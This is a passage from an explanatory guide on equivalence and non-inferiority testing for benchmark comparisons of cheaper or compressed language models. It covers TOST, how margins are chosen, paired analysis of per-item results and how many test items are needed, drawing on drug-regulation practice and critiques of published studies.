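Lakens describes four possible results of running TOST alongside the ordinary test of no difference. The observed loss of 0.8 points can produce any of three, depending on the number of items. A larger loss produces the fourth.

| Shared items | Observed difference | 90% interval | p-value, no difference | p-value, TOST | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.8 | −2.60 to +1.00 | 0.47 | 0.14 | Neither different nor equivalent |
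| 4,000 | −0.8 | −1.70 to +0.10 | 0.14 | 0.014 | Equivalent, not different |
| 16,000 | −0.8 | −1.25 to −0.35 | 0.003 | below 0.001 | Different and equivalent |
| 4,000 | −2.5 | −3.40 to −1.60 | below 0.001 | 0.82 | Different, not equivalent |

With 1,000 items, the result is inconclusive, and the developer has no grounds for writing either "no loss" or "a loss".

With 4,000 items, the difference is still not significant, but the developer can now write that the cheaper system performs within 2 points of the full one.

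In the 16,000-item result, the systems are both significantly different and equivalent because one test checks for any difference and the other checks whether the difference is within the margin. The cheaper system is almost certainly worse, but almost certainly by less than 2 points. Tomek and colleagues give a similar example, in which a large sample shows a real difference in heart rate that is smaller than their chosen margin of 3 beats a minute. The developer should report the loss as well as the equivalence, for example as "equivalent within 2 points, with an estimated loss of 0.8", because "no difference" would be false.

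In the last row, the cheaper system scores 2.5 points lower on 4,000 items. The data show a loss, but the interval includes losses smaller and larger than 2 points, so the data do not show that the loss exceeds 2 points. To show that, the whole interval would have to lie below −2, as it would with an observed loss of 3.5 points (−4.40 to −2.60). "Not equivalent" in the table therefore means only that the developer has failed to show equivalence.

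The rows describe separate evaluations, each with a size fixed in advance. A developer who fails to show equivalence on 1,000 items, adds 3,000 more and tests again has had two chances at a false positive, so the 5% limit no longer holds. The European Medicines Agency advises against adjusting the sample size partway through an equivalence or non-inferiority trial unless the company uses methods that control the error rate.

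### When one bound is enough

A non-inferiority test uses only the lower-bound half of TOST, with null hypothesis δ ≤ −2 and test statistic z_L. In the running example, the non-inferiority p-values are 0.14 at 1,000 items, 0.014 at 4,000 and below 0.001 at 16,000. They match the TOST p-values because the observed difference is a loss, so it is closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

Non-inferiority and equivalence tests can give different results when the cheaper system scores higher. Suppose it scores 1.5 points above the full system on 4,000 items, with the same 12% discordance rate. The 90% interval runs from +0.60 to +2.40. The cheaper system easily passes the test against the lower bound, so it is non-inferior, but it fails the test against the upper bound (p = 0.18), so the developer has not shown equivalence.

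Whether that failure matters depends on what the system is for. If it answers customers' questions, an extra 2.4 points of accuracy does no harm, and a non-inferiority test is enough. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes a one-sided claim for the same reason. These trials aim to show that a new drug is not materially worse than the existing one, and it may well be better.

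Developers need to test both bounds when they replace a measuring instrument, such as a grading model or a benchmark, because scores that are too high or too low can both do harm. For example, many developers use one language model to grade another's answers, and may want to replace an expensive grader with a cheap one. The score is the share of answers that each grader marks as correct. If the cheap grader's share is 1.5 points higher, with an interval up to 2.4, it may be inflating results by more than the margin. A model that missed a required pass mark under the old grader could then reach it under the new one without having improved. A grader that marks too few answers as correct causes the opposite error. The same risks apply when a shorter benchmark replaces a longer one.

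Which direction is harmful also depends on what the score measures. For a rate of harmful answers or fabricated facts, higher is worse, so a non-inferiority test has to use the upper bound. The European Medicines Agency calls the medical version non-inferior safety, which means showing that a drug does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount.

"Non-inferior" can mislead readers who take it literally. In one FDA illustration, a drug's 95% interval lies entirely on the worse side of zero but within the margin. The drug meets the standard for non-inferiority even though the trial shows that it is inferior. The same is true of the cheaper system with 16,000 items. FDA's use of the term also means less than many readers would expect, because these trials are meant to show that a new drug works, not that it works as well as the old one. The margin can be as large as the old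 drug's entire known advantage over a placebo. A developer who uses the term should always state the margin.

### The significance levels that regulators use

Regulators use different levels for different purposes. For bioequivalence, both FDA and the M13A guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonizes drug rules, use the 90% confidence interval. M13A describes this as equivalent to two one-sided t-tests at the 5% level.

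Regulators are stricter about non-inferiority trials. FDA generally uses the 95% interval, which makes the one-sided test a 2.5% test. It explains that there is a strong tendency to be conservative because a false conclusion could put an ineffective drug on the market. The European Medicines Agency recommended the 95% interval for non-inferiority in its 2005 guideline. Its 2025 draft keeps that level and also applies it to equivalence in clinical outcomes, but doesn't cover bioequivalence. In Europe, a company would therefore use a 90% interval to show that two tablets deliver the same amount of drug to the blood, but a 95% interval to show that two treatments have the same effect on patients.

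ICH E9 gives a more general reason for the 2.5% level. An ordinary two-sided test at 5% allows a 2.5% error rate in each direction, and setting one-sided tests at 2.5% keeps them consistent with it. Otherwise a company could make its test easier to pass by calling it one-sided. The guideline also treats the choice of error rate as separate from the choice between one bound and two, so no rule requires 2.5% for non-inferiority and 5% for equivalence.

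For the compressed model, the 4,000-item result passes at either level. Its p-value is 0.014, and its 95% interval, from −1.87 to +0.27, lies inside the bounds. The 1.0-point loss on 4,000 items, with a p-value of 0.034, would pass at 5%, the level used for tablets, but fail at 2.5%, the level used for clinical outcomes. A developer who could choose the level after seeing the scores would always choose 5%, so the developer has to fix it in advance, along with the margin. The stricter level is practical, because moving from 5% to 2.5% while keeping an 80% chance of success takes only about 23% more items if the two systems truly perform equally well.

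## How equivalence bounds are chosen

The cheaper system that scored 0.8 points lower on 4,000 items passed the equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. With a margin of 1.5 points, it would have failed on the same data, because the 90% interval extends to a loss of 1.70 points. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim of equivalence unless the developer states the margin, and the claim is useful only if a loss of that size doesn't matter to the people who will use the system.

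The equivalence margin is an input to the test, which only checks whether the data rule out differences that large. Testing on a million items would measure the loss very precisely, but it still wouldn't show whether a 2-point loss matters.

The same margin can also mean different things on different benchmarks. A system that falls from 72% to 70% makes about 7% more errors, while one that falls from 98% to 96% makes twice as many. A developer who reuses a hard benchmark's 2-point margin on an easy one is therefore making a much weaker claim of equivalence.

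### What a wrong answer costs

The most direct method is to compare the money saved with the cost of the extra errors. Suppose the cheaper system saves 0.4 cents a query, and a wrong answer costs 20 cents in staff time to correct. The extra errors cancel the saving when accuracy falls by 0.4/20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Lakens says researchers should ideally set bounds in the units of the original measurement, using either this kind of cost–benefit analysis or the predictions of a theory.

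The weakness of this approach is that the cost of a wrong answer is usually a guess. If a wrong answer costs 10 cents, the break-even loss is 4 points, but if it costs a dollar, the break-even loss is only 0.4 points. An average cost is also a poor guide to a system whose errors are mostly harmless but occasionally disastrous.

Two further problems call for a smaller margin. At the break-even point of 2 points, the switch gains nothing, so a developer who wants to keep at least half of the saving needs a margin of 1 point. The calculation also assumes that the same party gets the saving and pays for the errors. If the developer keeps the 0.4-cent saving and the customer pays the 20 cents for each error, any increase in errors leaves the customer worse off unless the price falls.

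### Keeping a share of a known gain

Drug trials often set the margin so that a new drug must keep some share of the existing drug's known advantage over a placebo. The same reasoning works for a model. If full training raises its score from 60% to 72%, the gain is 12 points, and a cheaper training method that must keep 90% of that gain may lose at most 1.2 points. If it only has to keep half, it may lose up to 6 points.

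This method stops a developer from accepting a cheaper system that loses most of the gain from the expensive training, but the margin depends on the baseline. If the baseline is random guessing on four-choice questions (25%), the gain is 47 points, and keeping 90% of it allows a loss of 4.7 points. The gain from the expensive training is also an estimate. If its 95% interval runs from 8 to 16 points, a cautious developer would use the lower end and allow a loss of only 0.8 points, a tenth of 8.

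The baseline may have to come from someone else's data. Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe a trial of the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir that had no comparison group, so FDA reviewers calculated a margin from historical data on competing treatments. Similarly, a model developer who borrows a baseline score from another laboratory has to assume that the laboratory used comparable prompts and grading.

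### What users or experts notice

Medical researchers often look for the smallest difference that matters to patients, which they call the minimum clinically important difference. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, for example, how small a result could be and still change clinical practice.

To choose a margin for a model, the developer could give people pairs of systems whose scores differ by known amounts and ask which system in each pair works better. If people picked the higher-scoring system 52% of the time when the gap was 2 points, barely above chance, and 65% of the time when it was 4 points, a margin of about 3 points would be defensible.

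Setting the margin by the difference users notice can make it too wide, because one person sees too few answers. If a system is 2 percentage points less accurate, someone who asks 50 questions gets one more wrong answer on average and will hardly notice, but a service that answers a million questions a day gives 20,000 more wrong answers. Users also can't notice errors they have no way to check, so this method sets the margin too wide where they depend on the system most.

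Experts asked to choose a margin may not agree. Campbell and Gustafson recount the dispute over two drugs for an eye disease, bevacizumab and the much more expensive ranibizumab. A trial compared them using a margin of five letters on an eye chart, which some critics thought generous before any results came out. Many doctors decided that the price difference justified using the cheaper drug, and gave it to large numbers of patients before the trial finished.

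### Comparison with known gaps or noise

A margin can also come from a difference already known to matter for the outcome of interest. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves a muscle's force, perhaps by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that a change of about 0.3 pH units could weaken a muscle that much. They therefore set the bounds at ±0.1 pH units, since a smaller change could not account for the weakness.

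The link is weaker in a comparison of language models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people compare ten systems' answers to 62 questions with an expert's answers, using a five-point scale. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation from 0% (completely faithful) to 100%. Two systems averaged 47% and 49%. The other eight averaged between 77.6% and 80.5%, and the researchers used TOST to show that these eight were equivalent.

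The study set the margin at 5 points because this was far smaller than the gap between the two groups, which ranged from 30 to 48 points across subject areas. All 28 pairs among the eight systems passed at 5 points, and 24 passed at a stricter margin of 3 points. The study also planned a test at 7 points, but this adds no information because any pair that passes at 5 must also pass at 7. Testing a stricter margin is good practice because it shows readers how much the result depends on the margin chosen.

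But a large gap elsewhere does not show that a small one is harmless. If the researchers had added an eleventh system with perfect answers, the same reasoning would have justified an even wider margin for the same eight systems. The range of 30 to 48 also leaves out specialist professional knowledge, where the gap was only 19.2 points. And although the researchers say they specified the margin in advance, they justify it with gaps from the same study's ratings. The margin is easier to defend using the rating scale, because 5 points of deviation is a fifth of one step, such as the difference between average ratings of 1.8 and 2.0.

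The pass counts are also hard to reconcile with the unpaired test that the researchers describe. Scores varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so an unpaired test on 62 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a margin of 5 points, it would not find equivalence for any pair that differs by more than about 2.6 points, and three of the pairs differ by 2.8 or 2.9. The reported counts are roughly what a paired test would give, which is the better test for systems that answered the same questions. The eight systems are therefore probably equivalent within 5 points, but the unpaired test would not have shown it.

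The bound can also be based on how much scores vary between training runs. Suppose a developer trains the full system several times with different random seeds, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Two copies trained the same way would then differ by less than 1.7 points 95% of the time. The developer might argue that a loss of up to 1.7 points is acceptable because retraining alone can lower the score by that much. However, retraining raises the score as often as it lowers it, while compression causes the same loss every time the system is used. This method also gives a wider margin to a system whose training is less stable.

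### Fractions of a standard deviation

When a measurement has no natural unit, researchers often express the margin as a fraction of its standard deviation. In *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) advise political scientists who need to show that two groups were similar before one received a treatment. They recommend choosing the margin from knowledge of the subject, but suggest 0.36 standard deviations as a default for researchers who have no basis for choosing. The figure comes from a textbook on equivalence testing. Older simulations support it because imbalances of this size or smaller tended to cause only minor bias, at least when the relationships were linear and the data normally distributed.

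That default makes no sense for a benchmark. When a system gets 72% of items right, the standard deviation of its item scores is √(0.72 × 0.28) = 0.45, or 45 points. A margin of 0.36 standard deviations is therefore 16 points, so a cheaper system could score about 56% and still count as equivalent. Even the 0.2 that Fitzgerald used for economics would allow a loss of 9 points. In the study of response drift, where each item's score was already an average over 47 raters, 0.36 standard deviations is only about 3 points. The margins differ because of how the items were scored, regardless of how much a loss matters.

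Lakens points out that two studies can find the same difference with the same confidence interval, yet reach different conclusions under the same standardized bounds because their standard deviations differ. Researchers who find that undesirable should set bounds in raw units. Campbell and Gustafson recommend standardized effects only for measurements whose units are hard to interpret, and the percentage of questions answered correctly is easy to interpret.

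### The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

Psychologists often have neither costs nor a precise theory on which to base the bounds. As a fallback, Lakens proposes setting them at the smallest effect the study has enough power to rule out, given the resources available. With 100 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 0.414 standard deviations if the true effect is zero, so the bounds would be −0.414 and +0.414.

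For two systems with a 12% discordance rate, the same rule would give a margin of 10.1 percentage points on 100 items, 3.2 on 1,000 and 1.0 on 10,000. Because the margin widens as the number of items falls, a developer who wanted to claim equivalence would have an incentive to run as few items as possible, just as with the ordinary test of no difference.

Lakens replies that very wide bounds make it obvious that the study can rule out only very large effects. An equivalence result does not, in his view, mean that smaller effects are unimportant to everyone, and another researcher who cares about them can run a larger study. Lakens also asks authors who write "statistically equivalent" in an abstract to state the bounds there. This is a fair answer for readers who see and understand the bounds, but it fails when a release page omits "within 10 points" after "equivalent". It also gives the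 customer no reason to accept a 10-point loss.

Developers get more use from the calculation if they do it before running the evaluation. If the costs require a margin of 2 points but the planned evaluation can only support a margin of 3.2, the developer needs to add items rather than widen the margin.

The organic-food replication described earlier used a related rule to set its bounds of ±0.384 scale points. Following a proposal by Uri Simonsohn, the replicators chose the effect size that the original study, with 21 people per group, had a 33% chance of detecting. A result inside those bounds suggests that the original study was too small to reliably detect whatever effect exists, but that effect could still be large enough to matter, which a developer has to rule out.

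### Margins that depend on the result

All these methods lose their value if the developer picks among them after seeing the scores. Campbell and Gustafson examine an extreme case, in which a researcher calculates the 90% interval first and then sets the margin just beyond whichever end is farther from zero. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the margin becomes 0.51 and the test passes, as it would with any data. The interval on the 1,000-item evaluation runs from −2.60 to +1.00, so a developer following this rule would announce equivalence within 2.61 points, or within about 33 points if the system were 30 points worse.

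Under this rule the test always passes, so it no longer limits false declarations of equivalence to the usual 5%. In simulations, Campbell and Gustafson found that the error rate depends on how closely the margin follows the data, and that it stays at 5% only when the margin is independent of the data.

Taken literally, the statement "the difference is smaller than 2.61 points" is still reliable. It can be false only if the interval misses the true difference on the side nearer zero, which happens in at most 5% of evaluations. But a reader who sees "equivalent within 2.61 points" will assume that someone judged a loss of 2.61 points too small to matter, when it was only the number at which the test passed.

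Some regulators let a company narrow an equivalence margin after seeing the data but not widen it. Campbell and Gustafson quote a 2001 paper from the European Union's advisory committee on medicines, which gives the example of a bioequivalence study with limits of 0.80 and 1.25. If the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the company may conclude that the true ratio lies within that narrower range. If it runs from 0.75 to 1.20, the company may not widen the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this rule encourages companies to register the widest margin they can and shrink it later. A developer who reports the narrowest margin that passes also has only about an even chance of confirming it in a second evaluation of the same size.

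Campbell and Gustafson conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, and that fixing it in advance is one way to ensure this. In one trial of an inhaled insulin, the company set no non-inferiority margin and failed to show that its drug was better. An FDA reviewer still accepted that the drug was non-inferior, because the 95% interval reached only 0.3 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the standard margin for insulins was 0.4. Although the company had not set this margin for the trial, it was already standard and so was not chosen to fit the result.

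A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. Two large trials compared ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, with the older drug warfarin. Both met their preset margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. FDA's advisers judged the margin "too generous", and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage. A wide margin also makes a small p-value easier to get. FDA rejected a claim of non-inferiority for a heart-valve repair because the margin was so wide, even though the p-value was highly significant.

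Researchers have an incentive to publish, so Campbell and Gustafson recommend that they ask an independent party to set the margin. A company selling the cheaper system has an even stronger incentive to show equivalence. A large customer or benchmark maintainer could set the margin instead, provided they do so before seeing the scores.

A formula can also make the equivalence bound depend on the result, perhaps by accident. *Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2025) compares ways of selecting examples to train search-ranking models, ranging from random selection and keyword matching, which need little computation, to a pipeline of many neural models, which needs the most. It uses TOST to mark which of the trained models performed equivalently. The appendix defines the bound as a percentage of the observed difference between the two models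 being compared. That percentage is 5% in the main text and 1% in the caption of the main results.

No pair of models can pass this test as written, because the bound is a small percentage of the observed difference. If two models differ by 2 points, a 5% bound is 0.1 points, 20 times smaller than the difference. If they do not differ, the bound is zero. Yet Parry and colleagues mark many pairs as equivalent, including two models that scored 0.642 and 0.658 on a web-search test. Even 1% of the score itself, about 0.006, would be too narrow for that pair, while 5% of the score, about 0.03, would at least contain the gap. They must have used a different bound from the one they printed, and a reader cannot tell which. Their conclusion that elaborate pipelines add little may well be right, since many of the scores are close, but the equivalence marks can't support it until the bound is clear.

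Setting the bounds at a multiple of the observed difference larger than one would be worse. If the bounds were twice the observed difference, a cheaper system would pass only if its score was more than 1.645 standard errors away from the full system's, so clear losses would count as equivalence while the smallest losses would fail.

### Losses that add up

Even with a sound margin, small losses can accumulate when a developer replaces a system repeatedly. Suppose each new version is truly 1 point worse than the one before, and the developer tests each against its predecessor with a 2-point margin. On 16,000 items with a 12% discordance rate, each version has about a 98% chance of passing, and the chance that five in a row pass is about 89%. Five such replacements lower a score of 72% to 67%, even though each version is within 2 points of the one before.

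Requiring each version to keep a share of the gain also lets losses accumulate. If the original system gains 12 points and each later version keeps 90% of its predecessor's gain, the fifth later version keeps 0.9⁵ = 59% of the original gain, or 7.1 points. In drug trials, statisticians call this biocreep. Generic drugs largely avoid it because each manufacturer compares its product with the original brand, not with another generic.

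Developers can do the same by testing every new version against the first full system, using the original margin. This is easy if they keep that system's benchmark answers, though they will need to rerun the original system when they change the questions. If it is no longer available, they can divide the margin among the planned replacements. Dividing a 2-point margin among five replacements gives each 0.4 points, and testing against that narrower margin requires about 25 times as many items.

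### Reporting the narrowest bounds the data support

Hartman and Hidalgo expect people to disagree about the right equivalence range, so they suggest reporting a number that does not depend on that choice. Their "equivalence confidence interval" is the narrowest symmetric range within which the data would establish equivalence at the chosen significance level. With TOST, its limits are plus and minus the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For an observed loss of 0.8 points, it is ±2.60 points on 1,000 items, ±1.70 on 4,000 and ±1.25 on 16,000.

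This number is the same as the data-driven margin that Campbell and Gustafson warn about. It is legitimate to report it openly as a finding, because the true difference lies inside the range at least 95% of the time, but misleading to report it as if it were a tolerance. Hartman and Hidalgo ask researchers to argue that the whole range is too small to matter, and to put that argument ahead of the p-value. A customer who can tolerate a difference of 2 points can then accept the 4,000-item result, and one who can tolerate only 1 point can reject it, whatever margin the developer preferred.

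A paper on a trial of two anesthetics for heart surgery similarly acknowledges that its margin might look too generous, but reports that the conclusion would have held with a margin as low as 1.5%.

A symmetric range doesn't show the direction of the difference. On 4,000 items the cheaper system is very probably worse, since its interval barely extends above zero, but a reader can't tell this from "±1.70". The developer should therefore give the ordinary interval as well. If the claim is only non-inferiority, it is enough to report the lower end and say that the cheaper system is worse by no more than 1.70 points.

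Even with the narrowest range, someone still has to decide whether 1.70 points is acceptable. A developer who has already seen the number will be inclined to say yes, so the range works best alongside a margin fixed in advance.

### The objection that the choice is subjective

For the compressed model on 1,000 items, these methods give margins from 1.2 points (keeping 90% of the gain) to 16 points (0.36 standard deviations). A skeptic might object that such a wide range lets users choose a margin that gives the result they want, and that an ordinary significance test is at least objective.

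Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose different margins, but argue that "this subjectivity is not a flaw". Every scientific inference depends on its context, and a stated, justified margin lets others examine that context and object to it. Hartman and Hidalgo quote a related point from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, that researchers who change the range also change the claim. A developer who shows equivalence within a margin of 16 points has proved something much weaker than one who shows it within 1.2 points.

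Using an ordinary significance test doesn't avoid the need to choose a bound. A developer who treats "no significant difference" as equality in effect tolerates any loss that the evaluation is too small to detect. The number of test items then determines the tolerance, without anyone having to justify it.

Openness about the margin protects readers less when whoever chooses it profits from the result and when readers don't know enough to object. A customer may not know whether 2 points is a large difference on a particular benchmark. The developer can help by stating the margin in terms of its consequences, such as 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and by saying which uses it is meant for. A 2-point loss may be acceptable for suggesting films but not for checking prescriptions, so the same two systems can be equivalent for one customer and not for another.

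## Comparing two models on the same questions, and how many questions are needed

An equivalence test needs only the observed difference and its standard error. When both systems answer the same items, a developer can calculate both numbers from four counts. With an estimate of how often the systems disagree, the developer can use the same arithmetic to work out how many items to run.

### The two-by-two table

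In the 1,000-item evaluation, the full system and the compressed one produced these counts:

| | Cheaper system right | Cheaper system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system right | 656 | 64 | 720 |
| Full system wrong | 56 | 224 | 280 |
| Total | 712 | 288 | 1,000 |

Both systems got the same 656 items right and the same 224 wrong. These items affect both scores equally, so the difference depends only on the 120 discordant items, which one system got right and the other got wrong. The difference is (56 − 64)/1,000, a loss of 0.8 points.

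To derive the variance, we assign each item a value D of −1 if only the full system is right, +1 if only the cheaper one is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

1. The average of D over all possible items is the true difference δ.
2. D² is 1 on a discordant item and 0 on every other item, so its average is the discordance rate p_d.
3. The variance of D is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or p_d − δ².
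4. The observed difference is the mean of D over n items, so its standard error is √[(p_d − δ²)/n].

For systems this similar, the squared difference hardly matters (0.000064 against 0.12). The formula does not include accuracy, so two systems that score about 95% have the same standard error as two that score about 50% if they disagree on the same share of items.

A developer who treats the two scores as independent uses a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n instead, where p is the accuracy. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for a typical compressed model with an accuracy of 50% and a discordance rate of 10%. The variance per item is 0.5 under independence and 0.1 with pairing, so the standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times too large. The developer would need five times as many items for the same precision. This mistake is easy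 to make because popular evaluation software prints a standard error beside each model's score, and combining the two assumes independence. The inflated standard error makes a test for a loss more likely to miss real losses and makes good systems more likely to fail an equivalence test.

Readers can't correct the mistake from published totals. Scores of 720 and 712 are compatible with 8 to 568 discordant items, and therefore with a standard error of 0.3 to 2.4 points. The developer has to publish the four counts or, better, each system's result on every item. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that calculates the paired difference and its confidence interval from these per-item results. The library's example output has a 95% interval, but TOST at the 5% level uses a 90% interval.

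### A test that detects losses

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon adapted Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to determine when a small drop in score is evidence that a model has become worse. If two systems are equally accurate, each discordant item is equally likely to favor either one. Their exact one-sided version counts the discordant items that favor the full system and calculates the probability of a count at least that high if the systems were equally accurate. In the 1,000-item evaluation, 64 of the 120 discordant items favor the full system, which gives a p-value of 0.26.

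They tried the test on variants of several open models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total (20,282 for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B). Four of the changes to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were lossless in theory, such as running the same model on different hardware. Rounding errors still changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% to 2.8% of items. The test flagged none of these four as worse, but it did flag several compressed versions. The 90% intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

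| Model and change | Only original right | Only changed model right | Difference (points) | p-value, pooled items | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, different hardware | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 | −0.03 to +0.31 |
| 8B, 4-bit parameters | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.001 | −2.10 to −1.37 |
| 8B, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | below 0.001 | −1.10 to −0.48 |
| 70B, 8-bit working memory | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
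| 70B, 8-bit parameters (FP8) | 346 | 306 | −0.20 | 0.063 | −0.40 to +0.01 |

Pairing reduces the standard error, so the loss of 0.79 points is 4.2 standard errors from zero. It would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero if the scores were independent.

The paper's claim that its method can detect drops of 0.3% is based on the loss of 0.29 points, for which the evidence is weaker. Kübler and colleagues combine the six benchmarks in three ways: they pool all the items, look for the largest standardized drop on any one benchmark, and merge the separate p-values using Fisher's method. They flag a model if any of the three resulting p-values is below 0.05. For this model the values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Running three tests could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it stayed well below that in their simulations. The usual correction for three tests would lower the threshold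 to 0.017, and the model would no longer be flagged.

Like any test of no difference, this one can't certify equivalence. It flags the 8-bit working memory on the 8B model, although the whole interval lies within a 2-point margin. The 4-bit version has an observed loss of less than 2 points, but its interval extends to −2.10, so it fails to show equivalence at that margin. The test doesn't flag the last model in the table, but the evidence that this model is a safe replacement comes from its interval, which rules out any loss above 0.40 points.

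A developer can't turn McNemar's test into an equivalence test by replacing the 50/50 split it tests for with another fixed split. A true difference of zero always means that the discordant items split evenly between the two systems, but the split for a 2-point loss depends on the discordance rate. If the rate is 12%, a 2-point loss means that only the full system is right on 7% of items and only the cheaper one on 5%, so the full system is right on 58% of the discordant items. If the rate is 4%, the shares are 3% and 1%, and the full system is right on 75% of the discordant items. The developer has to test the difference in accuracy itself, as TOST does.

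### How many items an equivalence test needs

Suppose first that the two systems are truly equal. With bounds of −m and +m, TOST succeeds when

|d| < m − z₁₋α · SE,

where d is the observed difference and z₁₋α is 1.645 for a 5% test. When δ is zero, d/SE follows a standard normal distribution, so the developer needs a standard normal value to land between −(m/SE − z₁₋α) and +(m/SE − z₁₋α). For a power of 1 − β, it may miss this range with probability β, which splits equally between the two sides. Each side therefore gets β/2, and

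m/SE = z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂.

Substituting SE = √(p_d/n) and solving for n gives

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² · p_d/m².

For 80% power, β is 0.2 and z₁₋β/₂ is 1.282. With a discordance rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.12/0.02², or about 2,570 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of items to about 10,280, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

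If the compressed model is truly 0.8 points worse, it starts only 1.2 points from the lower bound, and it almost never fails against the upper one. The whole of β then belongs to one side, and the formula becomes

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · (p_d − δ²)/(m − |δ|)²,

which gives about 5,150 items. For a non-inferiority test, which has only the lower bound, this version applies whatever the true difference, with m + δ in place of m − |δ|. The numbers below are for a 2-point margin, a 12% discordance rate and 80% power.

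| True difference (points) | Items for equivalence | Items for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 5,150 | 950 |
| 0 | 2,570 | 1,860 |
| −0.2 | 2,670 | 2,290 |
| −0.5 | 3,350 | 3,300 |
| −0.8 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| −1.5 | 29,600 | 29,600 |

If a developer plans for a true difference of zero but the system is actually 0.8 points worse, the planned 2,570 items give only about a 54% chance of passing the test. Tightening the margin increases the number of items needed even more when there is a real loss. With a margin of 1 point, a system that is 0.8 points worse needs about 185,000 items.

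The two formulas don't join up smoothly. For a loss of 0.2 points, the one-sided version would ask for 2,290 items, fewer than for a system with no loss at all. The true requirement is 2,670, because such a small loss still leaves some risk of failing against the upper bound. Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014), in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*, found this flaw in a widely used rule for drug trials, which switches from β/2 to β as soon as the assumed difference is not zero. In one case with 50 subjects the rule promised 80% power and the study really had 72%. The remedy is to calculate the power directly. With the normal approximation it is

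Φ[(m + δ)/SE − z₁₋α] + Φ[(m − δ)/SE − z₁₋α] − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. If the result is negative, the power is zero. The developer increases n until the result reaches 80%.

The discordance rate is a guess until it is measured, and a trial run may only narrow it to a range. If 24 of 200 trial items are discordant, the estimated rate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so the number of items required ranges from about 1,760 to 3,690. Planning for the larger number is safer.

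A rate of 12% is also too low for many replacements that are not compressed copies. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the variance of the paired difference on an item is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. At 72% accuracy, that is 0.20. A developer who swaps in a smaller, separately trained model will therefore probably need about 4,320 items, compared with 2,570 for a compressed copy.

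Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by leaving out questions on which the systems are unlikely to disagree. They ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing questions of this kind cut the benchmark almost in half and kept 86% of the questions on which a compressed, 4-bit version later disagreed with the original. This is reasonable when testing for a loss, because missing some disagreements only makes a loss harder to detect. In an equivalence test, however, it makes it easier for the compressed model to pass. The missing disagreements came to 3% of the full benchmark, enough to hide a loss larger than a 2-point margin if most of them were questions that the original got right and the compressed model got wrong. The developer also has to restate the margin, because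 2 points on the full benchmark is about 3.5 points on the shortened one.

### Required items by benchmark

Singh applied this kind of calculation to real discordance rates from 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The rates vary widely between benchmarks, and the required number of items varies in proportion to them.

The published formula uses z₁₋β where Lakens uses z₁₋β/₂. In an appendix, Singh correctly explains why the α term is one-sided, but does not discuss the β term. With these counts, a cheaper system that exactly matches the original fails against the lower bound 20% of the time and against the upper bound another 20%, so the power is 60%, not the stated 80%. The counts are right for non-inferiority, but for equivalence they need to be multiplied by (2.926/2.486)², or about 1.39, as in the fourth column.

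| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Singh's count, margin 2 points | Corrected for equivalence | Items in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 14,042 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 1,319 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 | 12,032 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 | 541 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 546 |
| BBH | 4.4% | 681 | 940 | 5,761 |
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 756 |

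GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and GPQA (graduate-level science) have too few questions to give 80% power for an equivalence claim within 2 points, even with typical discordance and no true loss. GSM8K does have enough questions for a non-inferiority claim.

The number of questions a benchmark needs has little to do with its difficulty. GPQA is harder than MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original models' median accuracy was 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. Yet GPQA needs about a third as many questions. The variance of the difference between the two systems comes from questions on which compression changes the result, so a hard question that both systems get wrong adds nothing to it.

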